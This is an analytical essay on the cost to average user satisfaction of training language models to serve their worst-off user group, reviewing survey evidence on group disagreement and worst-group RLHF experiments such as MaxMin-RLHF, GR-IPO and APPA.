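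*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) provides a rough lower limit on the share of questions that divide Democrats and Republicans. It uses at least 100 OpinionQA questions, or 6.7% of the dataset, on which the two parties' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. If the contested share were 6.7% and one group had 80% of users, the price of fairness in the two-group model would be about 2%.

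However, a party's most common answer can be on the opposite side from its majority. Suppose 35% of one party strongly agree with a statement, 10% agree, 30% disagree and 25% strongly disagree, while the figures for the other party are 25%, 15%, 25% and 35%. The most common answers are at opposite ends of the scale, yet most people in both parties disagree with the statement. According to the paper, the two parties' overall distributions of answers are similar on many of the 100 questions. Weighting each question by the gap between the parties would therefore reduce the contribution of these questions to the effective contested share, in some cases to almost nothing.

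Most other published counts come from questions selected for disagreement or agreement. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) trains models on the 500 questions, out of 1,078, with the largest gaps between the parties. Santurkar and colleagues picked 500 questions on which the groups they studied often disagreed.

Pollsters looking for common ground have instead selected policies that both parties support. YouGov identified more than 100 national policy proposals that over half of each party supports. Voice of the People's *The National Common Ground* lists 112 policies with majority support in both parties, including 88 that more than two thirds of each party supports. Many of these policies come from bills in Congress, so they are not trivial. But calculating how often the parties agree would also require the number of proposals that failed to get majority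 support in both.

Maximin wouldn't hurt the average American much even if the reversal rate between the parties were high, because the parties are close to the same size. With a 52/48 split, even direct opposition would lower the average by only about 4%. The average user loses far more when a small group, such as a religious minority, is opposed to a large and united one. Party politics, which gets most of the attention in research on AI and opinion, is therefore a poor example of when maximin lowers the average most.

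### Moral dilemmas where the groups lean the same way

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and grouped countries with similar preferences into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

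The clusters differ mostly in how strong their preferences are. People in all three tended to spare humans rather than animals, more lives rather than fewer, and the young rather than the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern one. If a dilemma involves only one of these features, such as a child against an old man, the majorities can still agree, and maximin then requires no trade-off between the clusters.

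As with the kidney patients, reversals can appear when features favor opposite sides. Suppose one cluster gives youth a weight of 3 and an extra life a weight of 2, while another gives them weights of 1 and 2. If the choice is between one child and two old people, the first cluster spares the child and the second spares the old people. The reversal rate therefore depends on how often features conflict within a dilemma, and it can't be calculated from averages for each feature. The participants were also volunteers, so they may not represent their countries.

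### Why a survey option is not a chatbot response

People with opposed political opinions will reject each other's positions in a survey, but they can still agree about how a chatbot should behave, because its responses are text that somebody wanted for some purpose. Two people who disagree about gun laws may both want an accurate account of what the law is. If each asks for an essay defending their own view, both want the chatbot to write the essay they asked for. Their agreement may not last if one of them is asked to judge the other's essay.

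Some OpinionQA questions are about people's lives rather than their opinions, such as whether they keep the guns in their home loaded or have missed a promotion because they have children. Differences between groups on these questions can't be used to infer which model response either group would prefer. People with the same opinion may also want different responses, for instance if one wants support for it and the other wants to hear the best objections. Santurkar and colleagues treat it as an open question whether results from multiple-choice surveys carry over to open-ended text.

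The survey behind the Community Alignment dataset offers some evidence that differences in values between countries don't carry over directly to preferences between chatbot responses. Zhang, Milli and colleagues based the survey on the two dimensions of values that best separate countries in the World Values Survey, which asks about matters such as God, abortion and national pride. When people chose between chatbot responses that differed along the same dimensions, the five countries' results looked very similar, and the variation was between individuals within each country. The researchers suspect that this is because their prompts were everyday and non-political. If so, political prompts might still separate the countries, but a developer can't assume that they would from the World Values Survey alone.

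### What people chose when a balanced response was available

For this survey, YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 prompts, drawn at random from a set of 60, and chose one of four responses to each. For three of the responses, the researchers instructed a Llama model to express different values, and generally selected two responses that took opposite sides and one that was balanced. The fourth was the model's default response, with no instruction about values.

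One prompt says that the user is very tired and asks whether they can skip exercise today. The traditional response tells the user to push through, the secular-rational response says it's fine to rest, and the balanced response suggests a shorter or easier workout. In this case it is easy to see how the balanced response could satisfy both sides. (The design wasn't perfectly uniform. The set for "What capabilities do you have?" has two secular-rational responses and no traditional one.)

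The researchers averaged each person's choices, scoring a secular-rational response as 1, a balanced response as 0.5 and a traditional response as 0. They did the same for survival and self-expression values. In every country, the scores formed a single peak near 0.5. This doesn't show that most people prefer balance, because a person can score 0.5 with any share of balanced choices, including none if they split evenly between traditional and secular-rational responses.

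Each score is even harder to interpret because it is based on few choices. About 70% of the prompts (42) involved the two main dimensions, so each person saw about 14 of these, or seven per dimension if they were evenly divided. The main analysis excludes prompts on which the person chose the default response, which Americans did 61% of the time. That leaves about three choices per dimension for a typical American.

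With three choices there are 27 possible sequences of responses, and seven of them average exactly 0.5. One of the seven consists entirely of balanced responses, and the other six contain one response of each kind.

So few choices also make the differences between people look larger than they are. Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the English answers of 21 language models cover a range of scores that includes only 41% of people. If that range begins near 0.5 on both dimensions, and three choices count toward each dimension, about 40% of people picking at random would fall inside it. The spread of scores therefore isn't enough to show that people have stable and different values, though they probably weren't choosing at random.

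The share of people who chose the balanced response on each prompt would be more useful than these averages, but it would still be only a lower limit on the share who find that response acceptable, because each person could pick just one. For example, if 45% chose each side and 10% chose the balanced response, the other 90% might all have ranked the balanced response second and been nearly as happy with it. Measuring the value of a compromise, $c$, requires ratings of all the responses.

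People chose the default response 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In the first three countries, they chose it more often than the two opposed responses and the balanced one combined. If most people in each of two groups prefer the default on a prompt, that prompt isn't contested, whatever the groups' values are.

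However, the researchers generally classified the default response as secular-rational or self-expressive rather than neutral, so some people may have chosen it for its values and others because it was the most useful answer. The lower figures in Brazil and India might mean that the default suited people there less well, or that translation made it worse.

The larger Community Alignment dataset doesn't show how opposed people are on politics. Its shared prompts, each judged by at least ten people, exclude politics by design. Participants could raise politics and religion in their own prompts, but usually only one person saw the responses to those, so they don't show whether another group would have chosen differently.

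### Balanced answers to political questions

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) tests political compromise in a large study of American users. It counts a response as neutral if both political sides approve of it. Replacing a one-sided response with a balanced one lowered approval by less than 10%, and the study concludes that broad approval is possible even on highly contentious issues.

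Suppose two opposed groups approve equally of their own favourite responses, and each group's approval of a balanced response is at most 10% lower. Maximin can then reduce average approval by at most 10%, however unequal the groups are in size, because the balanced response would give every user at least 90% of their highest possible approval. Without such a compromise, the limit for two groups is close to 50%.

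The actual cost would often be lower, and it depends on how much each side dislikes the other's favourite. Suppose each side's approval is 0.70 for its own favourite, 0.63 for the balanced response and 0.40 for the other side's favourite. With an 80/20 split, always giving the majority's favourite yields an average of 0.64, so the balanced response costs only 1.6%. With a 95/5 split, it costs 8%. (The 0.40 is invented, since a figure for the loss from balance doesn't determine it.)

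The 10% figure covers the study's topics as a whole, and it could be much higher for a particular topic. Each side's average approval also rarely exceeded 0.70. Compromise can explain little of that shortfall, because if a balanced response scores 0.70, a one-sided response scoring at most 10% more would still be below 0.8. People evidently object to political answers for reasons other than which side the answers favour.

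Existing models don't necessarily give the balanced answer by default. In the same study, the default responses of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's fell well below the frontier, so another response would have raised one side's approval without lowering the other's.

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied perceived political slant rather than approval. They asked 10,007 Americans to compare the slant of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, and collected 180,126 assessments. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' responses as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school.

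People can agree on which way an answer leans and still disagree about which answer is better, because a Democrat might notice a lean and like it. A more relevant result, reported in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), is that when the models were told to be neutral, they expressed more ambivalence, users saw their answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using them.

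To calculate the effect on the average, we would need to know how Democrats' interest changed. With equal numbers of users in each party, the average falls only if Democrats lost more than Republicans gained. The Polarization Research Lab says the instruction improved users' reported satisfaction, which suggests that the average rose. But the comparison is with the default answers of models that nobody had trained to maximise average satisfaction, so it can't show that maximin gives as high an average as that training would.

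### Statements written for a whole group

A language model can also write a compromise for particular people when given their opinions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker and colleagues asked people for written opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to read a small group's opinions and write a statement that all its members could endorse. The members then rated the quality of several candidate statements and how much they agreed with each.

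More than 70% of the time, people preferred the trained model's statements to those of models that had only received instructions. The researchers also had the model write some statements from the opinions of only part of a group, without telling anyone. Members whose opinions it left out were more likely to dissent. So a good compromise depended on information about the people it was for, and the statements weren't just bland enough for anyone to accept. A model that has learnt mostly from the majority may therefore write worse compromises for the minority, even when good ones exist.

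Bakker and colleagues trained the model to maximise the group's expected approval, which is an average. Their results therefore show that training for average satisfaction can find compromises by itself, as the two-group model predicts it will if the compromise is good enough.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues continued this work in 2024 with *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Their model drafted a statement, then revised it in response to the group's criticisms. The experiments had 5,734 participants in total. In a direct comparison, people chose the model's statements over those of human mediators 56% of the time. The successful statements took account of dissenting views while respecting the majority's position, and group members' views often moved closer together after the discussion.

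These experiments compare one compromise with another, so they don't measure $c$. To measure it, we would need to know how much each person would have preferred a statement of their own view to the compromise. The participants had also agreed to look for common ground, and they knew other people would have to accept the result. Someone asking an assistant a question alone has made no such agreement, and might be less patient with an answer that gives half its space to the other side.

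### Questions with no middle answer

A balanced response works best when the user wants to understand an issue. It can set out the main arguments and the known facts, and leave the conclusion to the reader. Both groups may find it slightly less satisfying than an answer that supports their own view, but it still gives them most of what they wanted.

Other requests force the assistant to choose between the groups. Suppose a user asks for a leaflet calling for an end to immigration. One group thinks the assistant should write any lawful political text, and another thinks it should refuse this one. If the assistant compromises with an essay covering both sides, the first group gets little from it because it isn't a leaflet, and the second may object to the half that argues against immigration. The compromise could be worth almost nothing to either group.

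Under maximin, the model would then have to write the leaflet sometimes and refuse at other times. People who made the same request would get different treatment, which many would consider unfair in itself. If the developer insists on one policy for everyone, one group will lose on every request of that kind, and the developer can make up for it only on other requests.

Many choices that look binary have a middle option. A shorter workout is a reasonable answer to the yes-or-no question about skipping exercise. An assistant could write the leaflet but keep its factual claims accurate, which might satisfy people whose real objection is to misinformation but wouldn't satisfy those who object to helping the cause at all. The self-driving car in the Moral Machine has no middle option because it has to hit somebody.

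A prompt's wording can also remove the middle ground between opposed groups. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that models did significantly worse on politically charged prompts. This is probably because a charged prompt assumes that one side is right, so a balanced reply contradicts the user, while a reply that accepts the assumption offends the other side.

Forced choices add more to the overall price of fairness when they are more common. If they make up 1% of prompts, the groups are opposed on all of them and 80% of users are in the majority, the price of fairness is about 0.3%. For an assistant that mainly writes campaign material or decides which posts to remove, forced choices could make up most of the work, and the price of fairness would approach the 37.5% for directly opposed groups.

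### Whether balance is itself a position

Some people object that a balanced answer takes a side. Someone who thinks that abortion is murder, or that banning it is a grave injustice, will consider an answer wrong if it treats both views as reasonable. Somebody also has to choose which two views to balance. A response halfway between America's two parties might be far from the centre in France, and it might leave out the views of a religious minority that agrees with neither party.

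Maximin needs a response that each group finds acceptable, not one that is neutral from every point of view, which the objection rightly says doesn't exist. Groups that consider balance a betrayal will give balanced responses low ratings, which appear in the data as a low value of $c$. The loss of less than 10% in the American study suggests that most people there didn't feel this way about most topics. It can't rule out a small group that did, because very low ratings from a few per cent of users would barely change a side's average. A developer who wants to protect such people would have to measure them as a separate group.

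Approval is a poor guide when a question has a correct answer. People can see an accurate statement as politically slanted, and the side that dislikes a well-established fact might give better ratings to an answer that presents it as one of two opinions. Training on those ratings would reward the less accurate answer, under average-satisfaction alignment as much as under maximin. A developer therefore has to decide which questions are matters of value before looking for a compromise on them, and the groups may also disagree about which questions those are.

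## What worst-group training experiments found

If the two-group model is right, maximin alignment should barely lower average user satisfaction when one answer suits everybody, but lower it a lot when a large group and a small one want opposite answers. Most of the published experiments found little or no loss in either situation. This is weaker evidence against the two-group model than it seems, because the groups in several experiments conflicted less than their descriptions suggest, and because researchers usually compared the maximin model with an ordinary RLHF model rather than with the model that maximises average satisfaction.

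### Two algorithms from 2024

Two methods of training a language model for its worst-served group appeared in the first half of 2024. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, starts from comparisons that record who made each choice but not which group that person belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and sets up one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

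The developer then trains the language model itself. Each round starts by calculating the average score that each group's reward model gives the language model's responses. The developer picks the group with the lowest average and takes one reinforcement learning step towards that group's preferences, with the usual KL penalty. Once another group has the lowest average, the next step favours that group instead.

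Picking the worst-off group means comparing scores from separately fitted reward models. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so one group's scores could all be ten points higher than another's even if that group is no better off, and training would then ignore the higher-scoring group. The published algorithm doesn't put the scores on a common scale.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how far an ordinary RLHF model falls short of the best a group could have had. With two groups, the bound grows with the total-variation distance between their choices and with the other group's share of the feedback. The published bound is proportional to the product of these two, but the proof supports only the square of the product, which is smaller. The bound concerns the harm that pooling feedback does to a minority and doesn't measure how much everyone else loses under maximin.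 It also applies when most people in each group want the same answers and the groups differ only in the size of those majorities.

The second method comes from Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It builds on DPO, so it has no separate reward model. The developer has to know each person's group from the start, and gives each group $g$ a weight $\alpha_g$. At every step, the developer draws one comparison, measures the loss $\ell$ (how badly the model predicts the choice), and updates the weight of the group it came from:

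$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g \exp\left(\eta \, \frac{N}{N_g} \, \ell\right)$$

Here $N$ is the total number of comparisons, $N_g$ is the number from group $g$, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. The developer rescales the weights to add up to one, then trains the model on that comparison with a step proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for small groups coming up less often. Losses accumulate in the weights, so if two groups start with equal weights and one's total adjusted loss becomes $1/\eta$ higher than the other's, its weight becomes about 2.7 times the other's.

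The method has two versions. GR-DPO uses the DPO loss, and GR-IPO uses the loss from identity preference optimisation (IPO). When the data contain only one choice for each pair of responses, DPO can treat that choice as certain and push the rejected response's probability towards zero. IPO avoids this by aiming for a fixed gap between the two responses. For the case where developers train only the model's last layer, Ramesh and colleagues proved that the worst group's loss approaches the lowest achievable level, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. (They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which now more often stands for group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.)

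The two methods define "worst-off" differently. In MaxMin-RLHF, the worst-off group is the one whose reward model gives the lowest scores. In Ramesh and colleagues' method, it is the group whose choices the model predicts worst, even if they are hard to predict only because they are erratic.

### Film reviews that could suit both groups

In their GPT-2 film review test, Chakraborty and colleagues had a sentiment classifier choose for the majority, who wanted positive reviews. For the minority, they always chose the shorter review. The majority therefore cared little about length, and the minority cared little about sentiment. The maximin model's reviews were about as positive as those from ordinary RLHF, and much shorter.

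This agrees with the two-group model, but it is weak evidence about maximin in particular. The majority were just as satisfied with shorter reviews, so a model that maximised average satisfaction would also have written short, positive ones. The long reviews were a failure of ordinary RLHF, whose reward model had learnt mostly from people who didn't care about length.

### Training on opposed instructions

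The larger tests used Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and groups that look directly opposed. Chakraborty and colleagues took the data from *Personalized Soups* (2023), a project on personalised models that deliberately collected conflicting feedback. They had GPT-4 play the users and gave it one of two instructions in each of three pairs:

- In P1, one group wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
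- In P2, one group wanted concise answers, and the other wanted very informative ones with no background missing.
- In P3, one group wanted friendly, witty answers, and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. The clustering step put every user in the right group after about four rounds. This was probably easy, because GPT-4 simulated every user in a group by following the same one-sentence instruction.

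To test the trained models, the researchers used 50 prompts and asked GPT-4 to choose between each model's answer and the answer from the untuned Tulu2-7B. A win rate of 50% means that training made the answers no better for that group. The baselines were models trained with a single reward model on data in which the first group outnumbered the second by various ratios:

| Training | P1: pupil / PhD student | P2: concise / informative | P3: friendly / unfriendly |
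|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

In all three pairs, maximin did better for both groups than the single reward on balanced data. It raised the minority's win rate by between 4 and 16 points over the nine models trained on skewed data. The majority also did better in six of those nine cases, and its largest loss was about one point, in P2 at two to one. Taken at face value, the table suggests that a developer can protect a minority with opposite tastes with almost no loss to the majority.

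### Why the table doesn't show that conflict is free

If we weight the two groups by size, maximin has the higher average win rate in all nine skewed cases. At ten to one in P1, for instance, maximin averages 57.7% and the single reward 54.2%. Since the price of fairness can't be negative, the single-reward models must have been well short of the best achievable average. The table therefore measures how much better than ordinary RLHF a model can be.

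Ordinary RLHF may do so badly here because when two equal groups choose opposite responses, their choices cancel out in the pooled data. Maximin training uses two separate reward models, and each gives clear scores.

The comparisons with skewed data may also favor maximin. Chakraborty and colleagues give only one maximin result for each pair of instructions, and they describe the clustering as starting from evenly divided users. So the maximin model seems to have had balanced data while the models it was compared with had skewed data, and some of its advantage for the minority could come from training on more of the minority's choices. Only the 1:1 row of the table isolates the training method, but the two-group model predicts no loss from maximin when groups are equal in size, even if they are directly opposed.

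To find the majority's loss, we would also need to know how well a model could have served the majority, but nobody trained a model for each group alone. The 57.5% win rate under maximin would mean a small sacrifice if a model trained only for the school pupils won 60% of the time, but a large one if it won 90%. A higher win rate may have been possible. At ten to one, 91% of the training users wanted answers for school pupils, yet the model trained without maximin won only 55.1% of the time by their standard, less than the maximin model, which was also trained to serve the PhD students.

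The evaluation also used only 50 prompts, so each one accounts for two percentage points of the win rate, and the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about seven points. The majority's measured loss of one point is equivalent to half a prompt, and the true effect could easily be a loss of several points, or it could be a gain. GPT-4 played the users, supplied the training choices and judged the results, so the table shows how well the models satisfied each group as GPT-4 simulated it. A win counts the same whether the judge found the new answer slightly better or far better, so win rates don't show how much satisfaction users lost.

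### How opposed the instructions really were

The win rates give some idea of how much the groups conflicted. If two groups want exactly opposite things, one prefers the trained model's answer whenever the other prefers the untuned model's, so their win rates add up to 100%. A higher total means that both groups preferred the trained model's answer more often than both preferred the untuned model's.

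For the single-reward models at ten to one, the totals are 100.2%, 99.9% and 101.0%. What the majority gained from training, the minority lost, just as direct opposition would produce. For the maximin models, the totals are 117.5%, 110.5% and 113.3%. Those models apparently improved the answers in ways that both groups liked, on at least a tenth of the prompts, which directly opposed groups could never do. (The totals have sampling errors of up to ten points, so only the overall pattern means much.)

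The high totals may have another cause. Chakraborty and colleagues don't make clear whether a model was given a group's instruction when it wrote the answers that GPT-4 judged for that group. The instructions begin "Generate/Choose a response", which suggests that they could have been used both to write answers and to judge them. If the model was given them, it could have written a simple answer for the pupils and a technical one for the PhD students, and the two groups would hardly have been in conflict.

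The accuracies of the single reward model are more informative. With equal numbers of P1 users, it was right about 66.8% of one group's test choices and 70.4% of the other's. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the ceiling of $2-d$ on the sum of the two accuracies gives

$$d \le 2 - 0.668 - 0.704 = 0.628,$$

so the groups disagreed on at most about 63% of them.

The accuracies also give a lower limit. When a reward model is right about one group's choice and wrong about the other's on the same pair, the two groups must have chosen differently. The gap between the two accuracies therefore can't be larger than $d$. The gap was widest at ten to one, where the reward model was right 71.6% of the time for the majority and 42.0% for the minority:

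$$d \ge 0.716 - 0.420 = 0.296.$$

So the groups disagreed on between 30% and 63% of pairs, again assuming that the test pairs were the same. All the published accuracies are multiples of 0.4%, which would fit 250 test choices per group. If there were 250, each limit could be off by about eight points. Part of this disagreement may be random, since GPT-4 doesn't always answer the same way twice.

It makes sense that the figure is well below 100%. A reader who wants an explanation written for a child and a reader who wants one written for a specialist will both reject an answer that ignores the question. The two responses in a pair may also be about equally technical, so both readers judge them on other grounds.

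With a contested share in this range, the two-group model predicts a price of fairness between 12% and 27% if the larger group outnumbers the smaller by ten to one and no compromise is available. The majority would lose between 0.15 and 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment could have tested this prediction by including a model that maximised average satisfaction at the same ratio.

### Five countries and a model that knows which one is asking

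Ramesh and colleagues tested GR-IPO on GlobalOpinionQA, using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They took each country's most popular option as the preferred response and a random other option as the rejected one. They trained Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with either ordinary IPO or GR-IPO.

Over five runs, GR-IPO gave the worst-served country a lower loss and a higher accuracy than ordinary IPO, and it narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served countries. It did this by putting more weight on two countries whose answers the model had predicted poorly from the start. If the group numbers follow the researchers' listing order, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five countries, at 712 questions, so a shortage of data can't explain its poor start. The researchers concluded that these two countries' answers were harder for the base model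 to predict.

However, the experiment doesn't work as a test of conflict, because every prompt began with "Opinion of people in", followed by the country and the question. The trained model was a group-conditioned policy, meaning one that receives the user's group as input and can answer each group differently. Even if Nigerians and Japanese choose opposite options on every question, such a model can give each group the answer it prefers.

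Ramesh and colleagues proved a version of this themselves. When the prompt includes the group, ordinary training aims for the same model that is best for the worst-off group. The model's answers to Nigerian prompts don't restrict its answers to Japanese prompts, so it can give every group its own best answers. In theory, then, helping the worst-off group doesn't require worse answers for any other group. In practice, a small model with limited training can't learn everything equally well, and GR-IPO changes which group's answers it learns best.

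Their paper also has simulated tests, in which points on a square represent prompts and a handful of numbered actions represent responses. Two groups value each action by a weighted sum of features, and the researchers fitted models to 300 comparisons. In some tests one group supplied 80% of the data, in others one group's comparisons were harder to learn from, and in others both were true. GR-DPO and GR-IPO had lower worst-group errors than ordinary training. They also did better than giving small groups' data extra weight, though only slightly when the groups differed in size alone.

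In the main version of these tests, the two groups agree exactly on the value of every action. For the second group, the researchers swapped the order of both the features and the weights, and the two swaps cancel out. The problem is hard because the model has to use a single set of weights on features that reach it in a different order for each group. This restriction causes the worst-group error, and a less restricted model could satisfy both groups.

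An alternative version in the appendix does contain a conflict. Both groups see the same features, but one weights them 1 and 3 and the other 3 and 1, and the model can't tell which group it is serving. If the points and actions are drawn evenly, the groups disagree on about a third of comparisons. When the groups also differed in how easy their comparisons were to learn from, GR-DPO had the lowest worst-group error of all the methods. GR-IPO had a higher worst-group error than ordinary IPO when the researchers measured the value of the chosen actions, and they attribute this to overfitting. This is the only test in the paper that makes one model choose between groups who want different things. The results cover only the worst group, so we don't know how much the other group lost.

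Ramesh and colleagues warn that, in general, their objective may be too conservative and lower average performance, and they suggest mixing it with the ordinary average. They add that their method offers no real advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

### Opposed tastes in maths answers

Two later experiments by the same team differ in how much the groups conflict. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) mainly studied how scarce minority data affect maximin training, but they also trained a maximin model for each task on the groups' true preferences, which removes any error from learning those preferences.

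Their film review task differs slightly from the original. The majority wants short reviews, and the minority's score gives 70% of the weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. A short, positive review can still satisfy both groups. With true preferences, the minority's average score under the maximin model was 0.808.

The other task was school maths problems. Both groups based 20% of their score on correctness. The majority based the other 80% on brevity, while the minority based it on elaborate, step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style. An answer can't be both very short and very elaborate, so the groups shared only the correctness part of the score. This time the maximin model with true preferences gave the minority just 0.415.

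The two-group model predicts a difference in this direction. If every answer were correct and each style score could reach 1, a short, positive review would give both groups a score of 1, but alternating between terse and elaborate maths answers would give both only 0.6. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different language models and different scoring models, and a Socratic score of 1 may be much harder to reach than a sentiment score of 1. The main results also include only the minority's scores, so they can't show what the majority gave up.

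### When a model can answer with a mixture

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) comes closer to measuring the cost because it reports the average and the worst group together. Its method is for groups that want to keep their data private. A central server trains the language model and sends the model's answers to each group, which sends back only scores. The paper compares three ways of turning these scores into one reward. The first takes the average over groups, the second takes the minimum, and the third, APPA, gives more weight to groups whose scores have been low in recent rounds. Under APPA, a group whose recent score is 0.1 below another's gets about 2.7 times the other group's weight.

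They ran all three on GlobalOpinionQA, where the groups are countries, and on OpinionQA, where they are American demographic groups. They used three small models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters. The method doesn't give the model the user's group, so a single answer has to serve everyone.

In one task, the model had to state what percentage of people would choose each option, and each group's score measured how close the model's percentages were to the group's own. With APPA on the country data, each of the three models had an average score between 0.82 and 0.86, and the worst country's score was less than 0.02 below the average. APPA switches to plain averaging when groups' scores are nearly equal, and it had done so by the end of training.

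A percentage forecast makes compromise easy. If 40% of people in one country and 80% in another choose an option, a forecast of 60% is fairly close to both. An assistant that had to either recommend the option or advise against it would have no such middle answer.

The other task asked the model to rank the options instead, which leaves less room for compromise because something has to come first. The trade-off was clearer here. On the country data, training on the minimum lowered the average score, while training on the average left the worst country further behind. The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on the American data:

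| Reward for Llama-3.2-3B, ranking task | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| APPA | 0.499 | 0.285 |
| Minimum | 0.434 | 0.294 |

Compared with APPA, which had the highest average of the three methods, training on the minimum raised the worst group's score by 0.009 and cut the average by 0.065, or 13%. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring the price of fairness. However, the average weights each group equally instead of each user, and the 13% depends on where the ranking score puts zero. The 13% is within the range that the two-group model allows, but this is a weak test because the range runs from zero to nearly 50% for two groups and higher for more.

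The demographic groups in OpinionQA overlap, which should limit the conflict between them. Srewa and colleagues plot groups that include men, white people, Southerners, Protestants and Republicans, and many Americans belong to all five.

### When training on the minimum doesn't raise the minimum

In the forecasting task on the country data, training on the minimum gave all three models a lower average score than APPA did, and also a lower score for the worst country. This can't be a trade-off between the two scores, since both were lower. A true maximin model has the highest possible score for the worst-off group, so the models that Srewa and colleagues trained on the minimum weren't true maximin models.

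The reason may be that, as they describe the method, they take the minimum separately for each answer, so an answer's reward is the score from the group that likes it least. Maximin alignment instead averages each group's satisfaction over all prompts and tries to raise the lowest average. The difference matters when one group can get its way on some questions and another group on others. In the earlier example of two topics, where each group cares mostly about a different one, dividing the topics gives both groups 0.9. Taking the minimum answer by answer would give that division a reward of only 0.1 on each topic, because one group loses on each. APPA keeps a running average for each group, so in this respect it is closer to maximin than the answer-by-answer minimum is.

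Optimisation may be another reason. Training on one group's score at a time discards information from the other groups' scores, and the worst-off group can change from step to step. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave erratic results. On the country forecasts, training on the average gave it a lower average than APPA did. On the American forecasts, training on the minimum gave it a higher average than APPA did, 0.823 against 0.780. When a method fails to maximise its objective, the gap in average score between two methods can be larger or smaller than the true loss in average score from fairness, or have the wrong sign.

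All of these scores also depend on another language model's predictions. Surveys don't put every question to every group, so a model called PluralLLM estimated each group's answers for both training and testing. If PluralLLM makes groups look more alike than they are, the measured cost will be too low.

### Low accuracy without a ranking conflict

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a small simulation that shows how easily other problems can be mistaken for conflict between groups. It used 60 simulated raters in three equal groups. One group preferred answers of 20–35 words, another preferred 60–90 words, and the third preferred formal, technical answers of 40–60 words. The raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time and made 971 comparisons in all.

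A single reward model trained on all the raters' choices was 46.9% accurate overall. Sorting the raters into three clusters and fitting a reward model to each raised this to 67.9%. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 73.1% for the group that the single model served worst, and from 56.2% to 63.5% for the group it served best. The researchers blame the single model's poor accuracy on averaging conflicting preferences.

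Conflict between the groups can't fully explain the pooled reward model's low accuracy. On any comparison between two responses, at least two of the three groups must lean the same way. Given how consistent these raters were, a single ranking that always followed the majority would match at least 60% of all choices. The pooled model was 13 points below that, and worse than a coin flip. It was a simple logistic regression on text features, and it probably couldn't represent a preference for medium-length answers or tell which kind of answer each prompt called for. A developer who saw accuracy rise by 21 points after splitting the data might wrongly attribute the whole gain to removing the conflict between groups.

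We can't infer from the study what the better-served groups would lose in a shared model, because it has no maximin objective and trains no language model. Each cluster's reward model only had to predict its own group's preferences.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite extreme, where the groups' wishes don't conflict. Its method limits the gap between demographic groups' results instead of raising the lowest result. In predicting whether people in US census data have a job, the method cut one measure of the gap from 0.037 to 0.007. Accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9%, a change within the variation between runs. Whether somebody has a job is a fact, so getting it right for one group doesn't require getting it wrong for another. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer whose users want different answers could narrow the gap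 without making some group worse off.

### The results by type of conflict

The table lists the worst-group training experiments from least to most conflict. The last two rows overlap because nobody measured the contested share in the maths task.

| Experiment | Conflict between the groups | Average or majority | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries (Ramesh and colleagues) | None for the model, which knows the country | Not the focus of the results | Lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary training |
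| Film reviews (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Groups care about different features | Reviews stay positive | Reviews become much shorter |
| Opinion forecasts by country (Srewa and colleagues) | Different opinions, but a forecast can fall between them | 0.82–0.86 with APPA, lower with the minimum | Within 0.02 of the average with APPA, lower with the minimum |
| Opinion rankings, Llama on US groups (Srewa and colleagues) | Different opinions, and one option must come first | 13% lower with the minimum than with APPA | 3% higher with the minimum than with APPA |
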